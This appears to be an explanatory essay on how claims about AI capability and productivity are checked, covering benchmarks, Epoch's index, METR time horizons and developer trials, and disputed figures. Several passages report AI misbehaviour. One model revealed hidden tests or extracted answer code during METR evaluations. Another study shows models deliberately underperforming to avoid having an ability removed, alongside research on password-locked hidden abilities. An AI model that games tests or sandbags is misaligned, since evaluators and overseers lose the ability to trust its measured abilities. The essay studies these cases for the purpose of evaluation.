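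Llama 4 Maverick did badly on the website Fiction.live's test of how well models follow a complicated story. The Decoder reported that with texts of 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Maverick answered 28.1 percent of the questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent. Meta attributed uneven early results to companies still setting up the new model, which may explain some of the gap.

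Programming benchmarks leave out parts of the job. In SWE-bench, someone has already noticed and described the fault, and a fix is known to exist. A working programmer often has to start from a vague complaint, decide whether it is worth fixing, and maintain the code for years. Errors also accumulate over long jobs. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would score 95 percent on a benchmark of single steps, but it would complete ten steps in a row only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10), unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

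A model with a high score may be good at the job, but the score alone does not show whether it is. A company that claims its model can do a job should test it on a fair sample of that job and have people who know the work judge the results. OpenAI points to its own benchmark GDPval as a step in this direction, because professionals write its tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Such a test would count as independent measurement only if an outside body ran it.

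### Old solutions announced as new ones

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which he said had been "open for decades". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unanswered questions. Other OpenAI researchers repeated Weil's claim.

GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. By 20 October, Weil had deleted the post and OpenAI staff had apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). A month later, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI correctly described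 the result as locating previously published solutions to ten problems. The Decoder pointed out that the search was still useful, because the relevant papers can be hard to find and often use different terms.

The false claim lasted only days, compared with years for UUNET's traffic figure. Bloom knew what "open" meant, and anyone could look up the papers. Competitors also had good reason to speak up, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called the claim "embarrassing." In the telecom boom, the data were private, and competitors who doubted the figure mostly kept quiet.

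The remedy is to have someone other than the claimant search the literature before the announcement, and to report new solutions separately from rediscovered ones. Mathematicians soon began to do this. An AI system solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a participant on Bloom's site known for finding earlier solutions to such problems searched for one and found none. AI also solved problem 397 that month, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) notes that it turned out to have been a question in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

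Such duplicates are common. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 problems marked open. The results held up for 13 of them, and eight of those solutions were already in the literature. A public record of AI work on the problems now has separate categories for these cases. By mid-2026 it listed 57 problems that AI had worked on without significant human involvement and for which nobody had identified comparable earlier work. It listed 24 for which someone found such work only afterwards. These figures count AI activity, so they do not show how many of the problems AI solved.

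## What outside testers find when they measure AI systems themselves

Anyone could look up the papers to check whether GPT-5's Erdős solutions were new. Checking most other claims about an AI model requires running it. A few organisations do this regularly, with different funding and kinds of access.

| Tester | Who pays | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research non-profit | Mostly philanthropic grants, plus company money for some projects | Mostly models already on sale |
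| METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents work alone | Donations | Models on sale, and some before release by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Voluntary agreements with developers, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Department of Commerce | Voluntary agreements, and models anyone can download |
| Artificial Analysis, a company | Businesses that buy subscriptions and private tests, including AI developers | Mostly the paid interfaces that customers use |

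None of these testers is perfectly independent. Artificial Analysis needs a reputation for honesty, but it also sells to companies it ranks. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has exclusive access to part of it, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which repeated UUNET's traffic estimate in 1998 without measuring anything. The department now runs its own tests through CAISI, but it also promotes American industry.

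Testers who want to test a model before its release have to accept the developer's conditions. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, tested it on five tasks and took no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. In return, METR could read the model's raw written reasoning, which ordinary customers don't see.

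METR got its deepest access in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data on Anthropic's research, including test scores of unreleased models. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which of them relied on redacted evidence. Similarly, in 2000 antitrust officials collected the internet backbone companies' real traffic data but published only the market shares.

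### Epoch's index

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score close to 100 percent. Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, much as examiners can compare students who took different exams if enough of them took more than one.

Epoch first puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts what a model would get by guessing and corrects for questions known to be faulty. The first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had errors in 40 percent of its problems, so a raw score of 30 percent counts as 50 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.6). If a model has several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch takes the highest.

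It then fits one formula to all the scores at once:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, where α is 0.08, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing between models near that level, but it cannot distinguish between much weaker or much stronger ones.

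Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These values are arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Epoch gives each score a 90 percent interval. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near 0 or 1 are of little use for estimating a model's level.

The index is only as independent as its inputs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, of which Epoch runs 13 itself, 32 come from other organisations' leaderboards, and 14 come from developers' own reports, mostly on older tests. METR's time horizon is one of the inputs, so when the two measures agree, they only partly confirm each other. The index also takes each model's highest score, which favours models tested at many settings, just as picking the best of several variants favours developers who test many variants.

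Epoch AI discloses in its *Overview* that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the method, received funding from Google DeepMind and had co-authors who worked there. This is less of a concern because Epoch publishes the code, so a sceptic could rerun it without the developers' scores.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but hardly better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can put people and models in the right order on both tests.

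### METR's time horizon

METR expresses capability as a length of time, which is easier to picture than an index but also more likely to be misread. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires people with about five years' experience on average to do its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

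chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 10 hours and k is 0.86. The model should then complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks, 50 percent of ten-hour tasks and 20 percent of fifty-hour tasks. A company that needs work done reliably should look at the two hours, not the ten.

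The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish a task faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's main difficulty is that it keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and even the expanded set was nearly saturated. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works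 at METR, told readers not to take the number literally.

With so few hard tasks left, small decisions change the result. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its statistics, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older models' horizons less (METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026)). In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to reveal the hidden tests or extracted code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted those runs.

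*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models' horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. That is a doubling every 110 days, or growth of about tenfold a year, which is almost the rate UUNET gave for Internet traffic. METR's figure is much better supported than UUNET's, because METR doesn't sell AI and publishes a method that others can criticise. But most of the times given for humans to complete the new tasks are estimates, and the rate applies only to the kind of task METR uses.

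Models did worse on tasks where success was harder to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still saw progress, rating Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

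The length of the tasks that AI models can complete can double at a steady pace even when the models' ability improves unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

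Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's summary of the results, the models' horizon on real work at 80 percent reliability was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. METR did not measure those horizons directly, because Naam estimated them by converting scores on Epoch's index.

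Some of the gap comes from how it is measured. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, so they take longer than an employee would, and METR says its human times are probably too long as a result. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But a factor of 33 is a lot for these problems to explain, and METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A one-week horizon on METR's tasks is therefore poor evidence that a company can give a model a week of its own work.

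### Three claims that outsiders checked

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved over 25 percent of FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10 percent.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better set-up, more computing time or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had tested o3 on an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. In December, OpenAI had said that the high score took a large amount of computing, and its chart included a lower result close to Epoch's. OpenAI probably did achieve the 25 percent score, but customers could not expect the released product to match it.

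Epoch later found errors in 43 percent of the problems in the main part of the benchmark. If the errors affected both tests equally, both scores would have been far too low. Dividing by 0.57 to correct for the errors would raise Epoch's result to about 18 percent and OpenAI's to about 44 percent, still two and a half times as high as Epoch's.

The episode also damaged Epoch's reputation. Its contract had kept it from disclosing that OpenAI paid for the benchmark until o3 was announced, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI could see most of the problems and answers, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on more openness. It still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI.

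A government can also have an interest in the result. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need its cooperation. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek was known for low prices, but CAISI found that one American model reached similar performance for 35 percent less on average. A model with a low price per word can still cost more per task if it writes more words. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates, much as the FCC's chairman had once used traffic growth to praise the FCC. Unlike with the traffic figures, other testers can download the DeepSeek models and check the results.

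The third claim came from Anthropic. In April 2026 it restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, without running new tests. It treated finding software weaknesses separately from exploiting them.

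To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The sceptics were partly right, because some of the tests they cited used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Other tests were too nearly saturated to show the difference. Epoch took many of the scores from Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models in the institute's own tests. As the technology reporter Quinn pointed out, AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

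The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Serious weaknesses recorded at 21 organisations in May were 3.6 times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and a company that spends 3.6 times as much on looking may find that many more weaknesses with the old model. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got one minor weakness and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch concluded that the jump in exploitation was real but that the jump in discovery might mostly be due to higher spending.

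### Strong claims that held

Mathematical proofs can be checked without trusting the person who claims them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic has much to gain if people believe the result, but that doesn't affect whether the proof passes the check.

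People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof does not rely on extra assumptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. These checks don't measure how much of the work Claude did, and the only evidence on that is Alpöge's account of guiding it.

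AI models have also nearly solved FrontierMath's hardest tier. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the corrected version. The tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so that score means 40 correct answers on the 41 private ones. Epoch agreed that the tier was saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Before Epoch's corrections in June, so many of the questions or official answers were wrong that no model could have come near that score by answering correctly.

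*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, which are closer to ordinary work. People judged whether a client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for its new Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

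The first of these results came from the benchmark's makers and the second from a seller's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the second deserves less trust. But the rise is too large for the usual kinds of inflation to explain. Even if the true score were half what Anthropic reported, it would be eight times the best result from thirteen months earlier.

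In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

### Why outside tests can come out too low

Outside testers often have to rush elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full time-horizon evaluation, so the ten business days it had with Opus 5.5 left little time to try different set-ups. METR does check whether a model had enough computing time to finish.

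Limits that make a test fair can also lower its scores. On FrontierMath, Epoch stops a model after a million tokens and allows its submitted program 30 seconds to produce the answer. A model that could solve a problem if these limits were doubled gets no credit for it. The score may be realistic for customers with ordinary budgets, but it is only a minimum for anyone who wants to know the most a model could do, for example to judge whether it could be dangerous.

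Faulty questions also lower scores, and testers may not notice the faults until models are good enough to expose them. After Epoch AI fixed a badly worded problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4, it retested every model that had scored over 10 percent on that tier, and two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved the problem (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the final count was higher.

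Public measurements also lag behind the companies' internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who looks only at released models can miss a recent acceleration that appears when internal models are included. This is the reverse of the o3 problem, where the developer had publicised a result that its released product could not match.

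A model may recognise a test and do badly on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents in which the developer would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99 percent when the documents gave it a reason to do well and 34 percent when they gave it a reason to do badly. Because the researchers supplied the incentive, the experiment shows that a model can do this but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary tests.

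Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal such a plan if the model writes it down. Another method is to train the model briefly on correct answers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) built models that did well only when the prompt contained a password. They found that training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. An outside tester can use this method on a commercial model only if the developer allows the tester to retrain it.

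## Claims that AI speeds up work and research

A model that does well on tests may still save its users no time, because they have to explain each task, wait for the answer, check it and repair it. Most figures for time saved are people's own estimates. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50 percent gain in productivity. Anthropic is an interested party, and the engineers were judging their own employer's product.

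An engineer who gets 50 percent more done with AI in a 40-hour week would need 60 hours to do the same work without it. To estimate that gain, the engineer has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, since nobody has a record of it. People may also mistake work that feels easier for work that goes faster. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because people who adopt AI early may already be faster or have work that suits it.

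A randomised trial measures how long work takes without AI, rather than relying on people's estimates. It randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, so on average the two sets are equally hard. If there are enough tasks, any large difference in time probably comes from the AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, the non-profit that measures AI systems' time horizons, ran such a trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large public software projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

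Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working times, including any corrections after another programmer's review, and usually recorded their screens, which METR could use to check the reports. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. AI was allowed on 136 of them and not on the other 110.

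METR measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The raw figure was +34 percent, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts that developers had made before the coin toss. After METR adjusted for this, S was +19 percent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39 percent. AI therefore probably slowed these developers down, though the trial was too small to say by how much.

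Almost everyone had expected the opposite, and the developers still believed it afterwards.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

By METR's measurement, a job that took a developer 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20 percent must have thought the job would have taken 149 minutes without it. The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times (1 would be perfect), so they had a fair idea of which jobs were long, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

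The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the projects' size and the AI's unreliability. They cautioned that the trial was too small to establish any single cause.

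Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, so the slowdown might reflect inexperience with the tool. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though that may be too short a time to see one. At a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), an audience member recalled data from Meta in which programmers lost time for some months before they gained any. Becker agreed that this could happen but doubted that it explained the whole discrepancy.

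Earlier trials had found large gains. According to Becker and colleagues, programmers in Peng and colleagues' *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) who used GitHub's AI assistant Copilot wrote a simple web server 56 percent faster than those without it. The two results are compatible because AI is well suited to writing a small, standard program from scratch but poorly suited to work on a huge project that the programmer already knows thoroughly.

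Other studies counted output, such as lines of code, and found increases of 14 to 51 percent. METR's trial is a good reason to distrust that measure. Developers who could use AI took longer to do the work, but they wrote 47 percent more lines for each hour it was forecast to take, so anyone counting lines would have reported a large gain.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. It applied to experts using early-2025 models on familiar code, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings or later models. Since then, the best models' time horizon on METR's tasks has grown from an hour or two to about a working week. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still useful.

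### Why the follow-up did not settle the question

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new recruits the cut was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

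METR itself called the data an unreliable signal, because random assignment makes a fair comparison only among tasks that enter the trial. By late 2025, more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks. One held back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

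Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts ten of them to four hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 30 percent overall. If the developer keeps five of the tasks that AI would shorten out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 20 percent, even if METR properly randomizes which of the remaining tasks are done with AI.

After the toss, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. AI agents made working time hard to define, because a developer could start an agent on one task and do something else while it ran. Someone who supervised two agents for an hour and recorded an hour for each would report two hours of work for one hour of time. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people who expected a lot from AI.

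METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and that AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on conversations with developers, which the first trial had shown can be misleading. Developers' refusal to work without AI is also weak evidence of a speed-up, because it shows only that they like it, and most developers in early 2025 believed in it too. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6 percent and reaches about 20 percent using assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high. AI therefore probably saved experienced programmers time by early 2026, perhaps a lot for the keenest users, but METR's trials don't show how much, and they are even weaker evidence about the stronger models released since.

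METR is considering several new designs. It could set the tasks itself so that participants couldn't hold any back, but those tasks may be as artificial as the web server task. It could assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop participants from choosing among tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep the enthusiasts in the study, at least for a while.

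Self-reports are easier to get. In a METR chart reproduced by VibeCodeHQ, technical workers put the gain in the value of their work at 1.6 to 2.1 times. Value differs from speed, since AI may let people do things they would not otherwise have tried. VibeCodeHQ also cites a less favorable figure from CodeRabbit, a company that sells software for finding problems in code. CodeRabbit found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human code.

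*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects social media posts that presented METR's follow-up as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. That number came from the ten returning developers, and METR had said not to rely on it.

### Two weak figures that spread quickly

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Toner-Rodgers claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations, The Decoder reported. No journal had reviewed the paper, but the *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, according to Futurism. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited the paper, according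 to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, came to doubt the research and told the university. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. By then Toner-Rodgers had left MIT. The website that hosted the paper removed it, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to an editor's note The Atlantic added to its podcast episode about the research.

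MIT cited student privacy rules and did not say what was wrong with the paper, so the public cannot tell from its statement whether anyone invented the data. The statement also does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists. It only removes one piece of evidence. That evidence had seemed much stronger than it was because so many respected institutions repeated it. Acemoglu and Autor said they were going public because the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science.

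Three months later, another figure with MIT's name on it spread just as fast, but this one was pessimistic about AI. Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, had written in July 2025 that companies had put $30 to $40 billion into generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" (MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025)). The press picked it up in August. The blog post *State of AI in Business 2025* (2025) describes headlines about an AI bubble and investors betting against AI shares.

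The definition shifts within the NANDA report and again in the coverage. The report's summary describes organisations getting "zero return". But Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes another passage, in which 5 percent of "integrated AI pilots" were "extracting millions in value" and most of the others had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact". Fortune (2025) described the 5 percent as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". The blog post combined the report's two passages and reported that 95 percent of pilots delivered no return.

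These claims are different. A pilot that saves a company $200,000 a year has a positive return, but it doesn't extract millions, and a large company might not see the savings in its accounts. A company may run ten pilots and profit from only one, so it gains even though 90 percent of its pilots fail. If the 95 percent is a share of all organisations, it may include some that never ran a pilot.

The sample was also small and not random. According to PPC Land, the researchers looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. If the headline 5 percent came from the 52 organisations, it would be two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate from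 about 1 to 16 percent. Conference attendees are not a random sample of managers, and companies choose which projects to disclose.

The figure also covered only official projects. In a separate article, Fortune reported the same researchers' finding that workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. Any time workers saved by using personal accounts would not have counted as a return on the company's investment. The research does support the narrower conclusion that many companies in 2025 could not point to a profit from their official AI projects.

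Readers trusted both numbers because they were attributed to MIT, just as they had trusted UUNET's traffic estimate because it was attributed to the government. But the evidence came from one student in one case and a small project in the other. The Toner-Rodgers paper was harder for outsiders to check because the problem was in the data, whereas anyone who opened the NANDA report could see that its definitions changed.

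### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, each improvement could speed up the next, an idea known as *recursive self-improvement*. The workshop report *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems are increasingly part of research at the leading companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. People also cite the share of code that AI writes as evidence. Anthropic says AI writes 80 percent of its code, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the figure among the signs that AI is accelerating.

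The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up work. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 80 of them. If the programmer spends all the time saved on checking those 80 lines, AI writes 80 percent of the code but the work goes no faster. If the programmer instead still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400 more, AI again writes 80 percent, and whether the work has sped up depends on whether the project needed the extra lines.

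Coding is also only one part of research. If it takes a fraction f of the total time, and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

If a team spends 40 percent of its time on coding, an AI that did all of that coding perfectly and instantly would make the team only 1.67 times as fast. The other 60 percent might go on choosing experiments, waiting for chips to run them and interpreting the results. This calculation can understate the gain if AI also helps with those tasks, or if faster coding lets researchers try experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

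Google DeepMind published better evidence in October 2026. The share of its code changes that heavily involved AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, and AI wrote over 75 percent of its production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Yet the laboratory's safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". About 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

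On 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

The two statements are hard to reconcile but don't strictly contradict each other. AI can contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up, for instance if each new improvement takes more work than the last and AI does the extra work. Things may also have changed between September and late November, though two months is a short time for that. The number of releases is a poor measure of research. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between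 speed and depth, not four separate advances.

Google also had different interests on the two occasions. A company gains from finding little acceleration in a safety report, because AI that rapidly improves itself is one of the dangers the report has to assess. Google gained from sounding as though progress was speeding up in a newspaper interview, when its parent company, Alphabet, was planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. The October finding deserves more weight because Google explained its reasons over several pages, while Kavukcuoglu offered only a general judgement, but both are Google's claims about itself.

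*When AI builds itself* supports Anthropic's claim of acceleration partly by citing growth in the length of tasks its models can complete, from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. This is evidence of what the models can do, but only weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. To measure that speedup, an outsider would need a record of how a company's models improved over time. They would also need the computing power and number of researchers behind each model, so they could separate the effect of AI help from the effect of spending more.

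## Counting who uses AI and how much

"Adoption", which companies and officials often cite as evidence that people find AI useful, can refer to several very different quantities. The number of people who have *ever used* a product can only rise, because it includes those who tried it once and gave up. The number of *weekly users* excludes people who have stopped, but includes anyone who asks one question a week. *Paid seats* are accounts that someone pays for, whether or not anyone uses them. A *firm adoption rate* is the share of firms that use AI for some purpose, whether one employee uses it or all of them do. The *share of work hours* that people spend using AI, or save with it, is more informative about its effect on the economy. AI companies also report *tokens*, the pieces of text that their models process.

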